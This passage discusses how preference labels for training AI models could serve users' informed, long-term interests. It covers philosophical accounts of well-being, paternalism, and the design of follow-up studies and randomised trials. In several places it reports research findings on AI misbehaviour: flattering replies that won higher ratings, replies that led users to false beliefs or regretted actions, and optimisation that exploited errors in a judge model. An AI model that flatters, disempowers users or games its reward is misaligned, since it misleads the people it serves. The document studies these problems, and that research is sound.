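Splitting the judgement leaves open how much each part should count. Coyne replies that any single reward already weights the parts implicitly, and that the developer must also choose what role raters play in setting the weights. A developer could avoid some of the weighing by rejecting inaccurate answers first and comparing only the rest, since a kind tone can't make up for badly wrong survival figures.

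### What you would want for yourself if you knew everything

Philosophers have an account of a person's good that closely resembles informed interest. Peter Railton gave an influential version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. On his account, A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's actual situation.

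Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them.

The account concerns what A+ wants for A, not what he wants for himself. A+ has no use for further information but may well want A to learn more. The same distinction could improve the instructions for expert raters. A lawyer asked which answer she likes may choose the terse one because she already knows what it leaves out. If the developer instead asks which answer she would want in the borrower's place, knowing only what the borrower knows, she has a reason to choose the fuller one.

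Railton also holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, not Lonnie-Plus's wishes, make clear liquids good for Lonnie. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have those wishes. On this view, an informed label is evidence of a person's interest and can be wrong.

The philosopher Enoch objects to views on which things are valuable because an informed person would wish for them. A reader quotes the objection in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post in which the writer gwern summarises the debate over such views. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the batteries wouldn't matter. Similarly, accuracy gives a developer a reason to inform raters only if their votes are meant to track something that doesn't depend on the votes.

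### Can anyone take in every possible life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Suppose A+ has to compare A's life as a monk with A's life as a father of five. If A+ has lived neither, he may not know what they are like. If he lives one after the other, his memories of the first will change how he experiences the second. If he forgets each life before he starts the next, he has verdicts from two people with different characters, and it is unclear how to combine them.

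Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, A may not care what A+ wants. A blunt person's fully informed self needs empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends. If the blunt person herself has no empathy, that self's advice may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate. Second, A+ may have no viewpoint of their own. Anyone able to appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable character on which to base a preference.

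Defenders have answered each point. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates them. According to gwern's summary, Tupa holds that a judge can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it, and Campbell accepts rankings that are accurate without being perfectly precise. gwern rejects the demand that the ideal judge never make a mistake. This last reply is persuasive for a developer who only needs a better label, since a judge who is often right can still be used.

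The objections about comparing whole lives hardly affect a rater who learns one relevant fact. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is not emotionally distressed and knows the available information. A borrower who has read the fee clause doesn't need to live two lives, and still cares about the same things as before. Sobel's problem returns when the choice would change the chooser, as with having a child. Parents and childless people can each report on one life, but they judge from within the life they report on.

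Rosati's first objection is stronger against an LLM judge when a developer tells it to answer as a wise, fully informed person would. The developer is then asking for something close to A+, and the judge may supply the wishes of somebody the user would not recognise. The objection also applies in part to experts, because their training may have changed their tastes as well as their beliefs.

Railton concedes in a footnote that giving people information may disturb their psychology and change the wishes an observer hoped to measure. Even a single fact could do this. A rater could learn about the risk of infection from a sentence giving the 5% figure or from a photograph of a patient in intensive care, but the photograph may also frighten the rater in a way the sentence wouldn't. A developer could check for this by giving the same fact to different groups in different forms. If the groups vote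 differently, the presentation explains part of the change in their votes.

### Training for long-term well-being

Two papers from 2026 argue that developers should look beyond what users like in the moment. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being and let users choose whether to switch it on. They describe someone who asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, and a rater comparing single replies would prefer it, but over several weeks such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship.

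They propose three kinds of training signal. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective. A more expensive one uses a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The most expensive compares whole conversations by what people report later, such as less regret or greater clarity, so it resembles a hindsight rating based on real outcomes.

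*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of effects, including lost skills, weaker relationships and emotional dependence. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first with AI while their expertise gradually eroded. A specialist could rate every response highly over such a year, because no single response did noticeable damage.

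Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys can be biased, sparse and intrusive, and that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional. Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures, and that what benefits one user may harm others. They say developers must state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and by which values, but they don't answer these questions themselves.

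The period chosen can decide the result. In the chemotherapy example, a survey of comfort after one month would probably favour declining treatment, while a count of survivors after eight months would favour treatment. The choice of measure can also serve the developer's interests. Denton and colleagues recall that recommendation platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back. A platform can score well on that measure by getting users addicted.

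### The case for what users want now

Critics see this as paternalism, or interference with people's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues describe this opposing view themselves. It holds that training on immediate preferences has produced easy-to-use assistants that most people like, and that a system pursuing users' well-being could become intrusive and moralising.

There are other reasons to respect users' present wishes. Users know much about their lives that no rater can see. Their later judgement is not always better, since people get used to bad results and justify choices they can't undo. A mistaken idea of the good life also affects millions of people when it is built into a popular assistant, whereas a doctor's mistake affects only that doctor's patients.

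Anderson and colleagues' comparisons show what the disagreement is about. They liken a good assistant to a therapist, a mentor and a parent who refuses a child candy. Parents may overrule children because children can't yet judge for themselves, but adults choose their mentors and can ignore or leave them. The mentor fits the proposal much better than the parent does, because users would pick the assistant's role and could override its objections.

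Present wishes are not a neutral standard either. In the flattery experiments described earlier, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, and those replies also made them surer that they were right. An assistant trained on such ratings therefore helps to shape what people want as well as satisfying it.

### Correcting beliefs and leaving aims alone

A middle position is to correct users' factual mistakes and leave their aims alone, as the definition of informed interest implies. If Lonnie wants milk to settle his stomach, the assistant should tell him that milk will make it worse. If he wants the taste of home and accepts feeling worse, the assistant should help him find milk. Railton's account could go further, because Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to acquire different tastes.

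Beliefs and aims are not always clearly separate. "Most people who did this later regretted it" is a factual claim about attitudes. Under the middle position, an assistant may mention it if it is true, but may not treat the predicted regret as a veto. Repeating it in every reply would pressure the user, even if it is true.

The hardest case is a user who knows the risk and still wants the riskier advice. Suppose a borrower asks for the quickest way to repay a loan and plans to empty their savings to do it. They write that they know a broken boiler would then force them to borrow again at a higher rate. Response A gives the steps for repaying. Response B mentions the boiler, then gives the steps. Response C argues for keeping the savings and gives no steps.

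| Standard for the label | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| The user's present wish | A |
| Correct beliefs, leave aims alone | A, or B if it were unclear that the user knew the risk |
| Long-term well-being, with no override | C, if such borrowers usually fare worse |
| Long-term well-being, in a mode the user chose and can override | B, or a challenge followed by the steps if the user insists |
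| What informed raters would do with their own money | C, if most of them are cautious |

The last row shows how informed labels can reflect the raters' preferences instead of the user's. If 80% of well-informed raters would keep the savings themselves and vote for C, the formula for label bias counts the borrower's own preference as an error. To avoid this, the developer has to tell raters what the user knows and wants, and ask which response serves that user best.

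Even if only outcomes matter, C isn't clearly better. Suppose 1,000 borrowers make the same informed request, 300 would later regret repaying, and C persuades them all to keep their savings. C spares 300 people regret but talks 700 out of a repayment they would have been glad they made. This does more good than harm only if the average regret is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the average missed benefit. That is doubtful for a loan but plausible for an irreversible injury, so the case for paternalism is stronger when the harm is severe and permanent.

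Rosati's "ordinary optimal conditions" suggest a narrower exception. Someone in an acute crisis may know every relevant fact about a dangerous plan and still not meet those conditions because of emotional distress. An assistant can then slow down and suggest help without assuming that the person's lasting aims are mistaken. But a few messages are weak evidence of someone's state of mind, and a developer who counted every worried borrower as distressed would bring back the paternalism that the middle position was meant to avoid.

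## Testing whether informed labels match users' real interests

A developer who has decided that labels should serve users' own aims still has to find out whether informed labels do so better than ordinary ones. Suppose one assistant learned from ordinary labels and another from lawyers who had read the loan contracts. The second assistant warns borrowers about early repayment fees more often, but that alone doesn't show that its borrowers end up better off. Five kinds of test bear on the question, listed here from weakest to strongest:

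| Test result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Informed raters agree with one another | They apply a common standard | Whether the standard is right |
| Labels match known answers | Raters can recognise a correct response | Questions without an answer key, and what users do with a correct response |
| People score higher on a task whose pay-off the experimenter sets | The assistant helps people reach that aim | Whether users have that aim |
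| Users rate the advice well days or weeks later | They approve after seeing some consequences | Errors they never discover, and how other advice would have worked out |
| Users assigned to the assistant at random fare better | The assistant caused the difference | Outcomes nobody measured, and people who dropped out |

### Agreement, answer keys and set tasks

The rate at which raters agree sets an upper limit on their accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. If two raters choose between two responses and one response is better, exactly one rater is right whenever they disagree. Raters who agree 70% of the time therefore have an average accuracy between 15%, if they are wrong every time they agree, and 85%, if they are right every time they agree. By the same reasoning, the HealthBench physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases, were right at most 89% of the time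 on average.

Questions with known answers expose the mistakes that raters share, but a correct response helps only if the user gets it, understands it and acts on it. A hypothetical medical assistant might give the right advice 90% of the time when it knows about the crucial symptom. If 70% of patients mention that symptom and 60% of those who get the right advice follow it, only 38% of patients do the right thing. An exam question always includes the symptom. A simulated patient may volunteer it too, as the simulated customers did in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, where they gave all their information at the start. High scores on exams or with simulated patients can hide a failure that appears only when real patients describe their own illnesses.

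In tasks with a set payoff, such as the RLHS shopping study, the experimenter can measure exactly how well each participant did, but the goal is the experimenter's rather than the participant's. Letting participants keep what they buy, as Allcott and Taubinsky did with light bulbs, would bring their choices closer to what they really want.

### Asking raters to predict long-term benefit

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so some researchers ask raters to predict them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Raters compared two highly voted comments on each request with replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing who had written which. The raters had experience giving everyday advice, for example as teachers, fitness coaches or counsellors. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may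 not technically be.

The raters ranked the AI replies above the human comments for overall effectiveness, and the gap widened when they ranked them by likely long-term benefit. In a second experiment, the researchers used a language model to refine both, with or without expert guidance. Refined human comments ranked first for overall effectiveness, but refined GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. Which response is labeled better can therefore depend on how the question is worded.

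Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, asked raters to rank the same replies twice, once by what the person seeking advice would want now and once by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting. In the first of two studies, 178 raters compared a standard assistant with three versions trained to imitate human advice. Each imitation beat the standard assistant in 23% to 25% of the immediate rankings and 25% to 26% of the longer-term ones. The imitations may have been worse in both respects, or the raters may have used one overall impression to answer both questions.

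The second study suggests that raters can judge immediate preference, longer-term help and risk of harm separately. Its 159 raters rated a newly trained model about equal to the standard assistant on immediate preference, but expected it to help more in the longer term. They also thought its replies were more likely to do harm. Finding out whether the extra help outweighed the extra harm would require following up the people who received the advice, which neither project did.

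A prediction of long-term benefit is still a foresight rating, made before the outcome is known. A rater who has never heard of early repayment fees will expect the reply that confidently says yes to be good for the borrower next year as well as today. Training on such predictions can also exploit their errors. When Kumar, Vold and colleagues used one model judge to pick the best of 64 replies, the improvement in quality measured with a second judge was only 56% of that measured with the first. They warn that their quality score is not a validated measure of welfare.

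### Asking the same user again

A user who has acted on advice knows more about how it turned out than any rater could have predicted. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect ratings made with this later knowledge during everyday use. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks them to rate the conversation. If a related email later appears in their Gmail, BITE shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

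Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both an initial and a follow-up rating, on average 44 hours apart. The ratings used a five-point scale:

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
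| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Most revisions were unfavourable, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The p-values seem surprisingly high given the counts. If 29 independent ratings of clarity had all moved in the same direction, the p-value would be far below 0.001. A value of 0.068 matches the usual approximation for four people whose average ratings all fell, so the researchers probably averaged each person's ratings before testing. That is a sensible way to handle repeated ratings, but it means the result for trust is based on at most eight people. With five tests, there is also about a 23% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck.

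Some revisions clearly reflected new knowledge. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another participant, however, became more critical of the assistant's constant approval because the surveys kept asking about it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues concede that they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and two days is too short for most consequences of financial or medical advice to appear. The study shows that a browser can collect paired ratings, but it doesn't establish how often users in general change their minds.

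### Who disappears from event-based follow-up

BITE's method of finding later events leaves out many users. It divides the number of distinct words that an email and the conversation share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and prompts the user for a second rating only if the result is above 0.5. If a conversation has 300 distinct words and a booking confirmation has 100, no prompt appears even when every word of the email is in the conversation, because the score is 100 / 300, or 0.33. The method also misses people who act in person, use another email service or talk to the assistant on a phone.

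Above all, it misses people who do nothing. Suppose 60 of 100 users act on a piece of advice and later rate it 4 out of 5. The other 40 realise that it doesn't fit their situation, ignore it and would rate it 2. A system that contacts only those who acted reports an average of 4.0, when the average for all 100 would be 3.2. The error can also make advice look worse than it was. A borrower who pays a repayment fee gets a notice about it, but a borrower whom the assistant warned in time may get no email, so successful warnings go unrecorded.

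A developer can avoid this by randomly sampling from all conversations and contacting the users on fixed dates, whether or not anything seems to have happened. Detected events could still prompt extra questions, as long as the main comparison doesn't depend on them.

### Ratings of conversations that users may regret

Later ratings also miss harm that users don't notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In a general sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which was the most common severe form.

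To study approval, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up. The share was still above average when the transcript suggested that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when it suggested that a user had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs.

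The difference probably depends on whether users recognised the harm. In the general sample, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude sometimes wrote back that they had immediately regretted it, whereas most people who had acted on a false belief still held it. Users rating in hindsight would therefore mark down the regretted message but could still reward the false belief. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the signs of unwanted action often included statements of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

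These data don't show that disempowering replies cause higher ratings. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The researchers also tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the responses that the model scored highest did not much change the rate of such replies, so the model neither strongly favoured them nor corrected for them.

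### Trials of AI advice

Random assignment provides a comparison group, which ratings alone lack. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with instructions that varied how cautious, practical and personalised the advice should be. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

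About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% followed it. But the advice brought no detectable gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group (−0.09 on a combined scale). By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (plausible range −0.07 to 0.04).

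The trial also shows how misleading later ratings can be without a comparison group. When asked on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who hadn't. Their measured well-being had also improved more. But the hobby group showed the same pattern, with a gap of about one point, so a developer couldn't conclude from the first group's figures alone that the advice worked. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards, whatever the advice is.

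The advice may have been useful despite the lack of a gain. The hobby group also talked to an AI, so the trial didn't test whether either conversation was better than none. A general measure of well-being may also miss success at a particular aim. A borrower who avoids a $500 fee is better off by their own standards, but may be no happier three weeks later. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and a safety filter replaced the few replies it flagged as harmful.

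In repeated conversations, ratings can also rise as people become familiar with the model. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. The model had access to earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a personal questionnaire for the second, and no personal information for the third. In all three groups, ratings of the model's usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session, or 0.56 points from the first session to the last. Without the third group, the researchers might have attributed this rise to personalisation rather than familiarity.

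Personalisation made no detectable difference to regret. However, participants were asked about regret over sharing information and over decisions made during the study, so their answers reveal little about how the advice affected relationships in the long run. Ratings of the advice would also miss some side effects. After five days, participants without personalisation and those whose model remembered earlier conversations had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the questionnaire group had not. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how comfort would have changed without these conversations.

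Longer trials have also found that momentary feelings can differ from lasting effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users lifted their mood during conversations but did not improve their well-being over a month. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

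Such trials can also detect benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to support students' well-being. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it. Positive feelings and resilience improved, though negative feelings did not. A purpose-built app differs from a general assistant in many ways, so the contrast with GPT-4o doesn't show which feature mattered.

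### A trial of the labels

None of these trials compared assistants trained on different kinds of labels. To do that, a developer would take one set of prompts, each with two responses, and have four groups label the same pairs: ordinary raters, ordinary raters given quotations to help them check, experts, and raters who have seen a simulated outcome. The developer would then train four assistants from the same base model, one on each group's labels, with the same algorithm, drift penalty and number of labels. A further comparison at equal cost would be fairer to ordinary raters, since one expert's fee can pay for many of their labels.

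The participants should be people with a real decision to make. Before talking to an assistant, each would write down what they hope to achieve and divide 100 points among their aims. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to an assistant without telling them which one. After one month and again after six, everyone would say whether they regretted their decision and score how far they had achieved each aim. Where possible, the researchers would also check records, such as a loan statement that shows whether the borrower paid a fee. They could then find losses the borrower had overlooked and measure their size, which they couldn't do with a yes-or-no question about regret. A fifth group with only a search engine would show whether any of the assistants helped.

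The trial could also test, with little extra work, how well raters predict benefit. Raters would read the conversations without knowing the outcomes and predict which users would do well. Comparing their predictions with the results would show how much to trust such predictions when no follow-up is possible.

### How many people it would take

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

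people per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ on how likely the trial should be to detect a real difference. The trial would compare each of the three informed assistants with the ordinary one, so the 5% significance level has to cover three tests, which makes z₁ about 2.39. For a 90% chance of success, z₂ is 1.28. The formula then comes to about 27 / d²:

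| Difference to detect | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 300 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 2,700 | 10,800 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 10,800 | 43,200 |

Akbulut and colleagues used simulations and a different correction for multiple tests, and aimed for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3. Differences between labels could easily be smaller, given the difference of 0.06 in the month-long trial. Detecting a fall in regret from 30% to 25% would take about 2,150 people per group. Detecting a fall as large as the one in the RLHS study, from 64% to 23%, would take only 33 per group, but in that study's task the two assistants differed on the very fact that mattered.

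The trial must be large partly because, in many conversations, the four assistants would say nearly the same thing. If the labels change the advice for only one user in five, and those users gain 0.5 standard deviations, the average gain is 0.1 and the trial needs 10,800 people. The researchers could instead collect each person's question first, generate all four answers, and enrol only people whose answers differ in substance. They would then need 432 people, 108 per group, and could find them by screening about 2,160. The result would apply only to questions on which the assistants' answers differ, which are the questions where the choice of labels matters.

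Two assistants trained on the same labels may behave differently because of random choices in the training process, and adding more users to the study doesn't remove this variation. If the average outcome varied by 0.05 standard deviations from one training run to another, comparing one run for each kind of label would have a standard error of at least 0.07, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.1. With five runs for each kind of label, the error from this source would fall to about 0.03.

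### People who don't come back

Keeping participants gets harder as the follow-up period gets longer. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks. Akbulut and colleagues, who needed people to return every day, lost 9.75% in five days. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with artificial characters, and only 439 (37.1%) answered again about a year later.

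Researchers can make up for losing a fifth of the participants by recruiting 13,500 people instead of 10,800, but this doesn't help if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 30% of the people who used the ordinary assistant regret their decision, compared with 25% of those who used the hindsight assistant. In the ordinary group, half of the people with regrets answer the follow-up survey, as do 80% of the others, so the survey shows a regret rate of 21%. In the hindsight group, 80% answer whether or not they have regrets, so the survey shows 25% and the better assistant appears to be worse.

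Equal dropout rates don't rule this out. If 93% of the satisfied users of the ordinary assistant had answered, both groups would have a response rate of 80%, and the ordinary assistant would look even better, with a regret rate of 19%. When a fifth of each group is missing, each group's true regret rate could lie anywhere in a range of 20 percentage points, four times the difference the trial is designed to detect.

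*Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction, which estimates what kinds of people return and adjusts the results accordingly. It works best when the researchers know something that affects whether people return but not how they are doing, such as how many reminders each person was randomly assigned to receive. Researchers can also choose some of the missing people at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephone and with higher pay. In the example, 52% of the missing users of the ordinary assistant regret their decision, so hearing from even 60 of them would show that something was wrong. Records that don't depend on a reply, such as loan statements collected with consent given at the start, are better still.

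### People whose aims change

When researchers ask participants for an aim, they may write down a plan instead. If a borrower writes "repay the loan by June", an assistant that rightly talks them out of it will seem to have failed them. If the borrower says what repayment is for, such as being free of debt or paying less interest, the researchers can recognize when the assistant has found a better way to achieve it.

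People's real aims also change. Suppose a borrower gives 70 points to being free of debt and 30 to keeping some savings. Repaying early rates 9 out of 10 on the first aim and 2 on the second, while keeping the savings rates 4 and 9. The weighted average is 6.9 for repaying and 5.5 for keeping the savings. Then the boiler breaks and the borrower reverses the weights, so repaying now scores 4.1 and keeping the savings 7.5.

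The original weights prevent an assistant from scoring well by persuading people to want whatever is easiest to achieve, while the later weights reflect what people have learned about themselves. The researchers should choose one set for the main measure before the trial and report results for both. If different assistants score best on the two measures, the trial results will not be enough to choose between the assistants without a judgement about which aims should count.

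Random assignment can at least show whether an assistant caused the change. If about 20% of the people in every group revise their aims, ordinary life is the likely reason. If 35% do so in one group, its assistant probably caused the extra 15 percentage points, and researchers can read those conversations to see whether it gave people new facts or kept repeating its own view. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices don't necessarily show a settled preference. They also warn that an average can hide harm to one group of users. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which groups to examine, such as people in debt or in distress, and recruit enough people from each to get a clear result.
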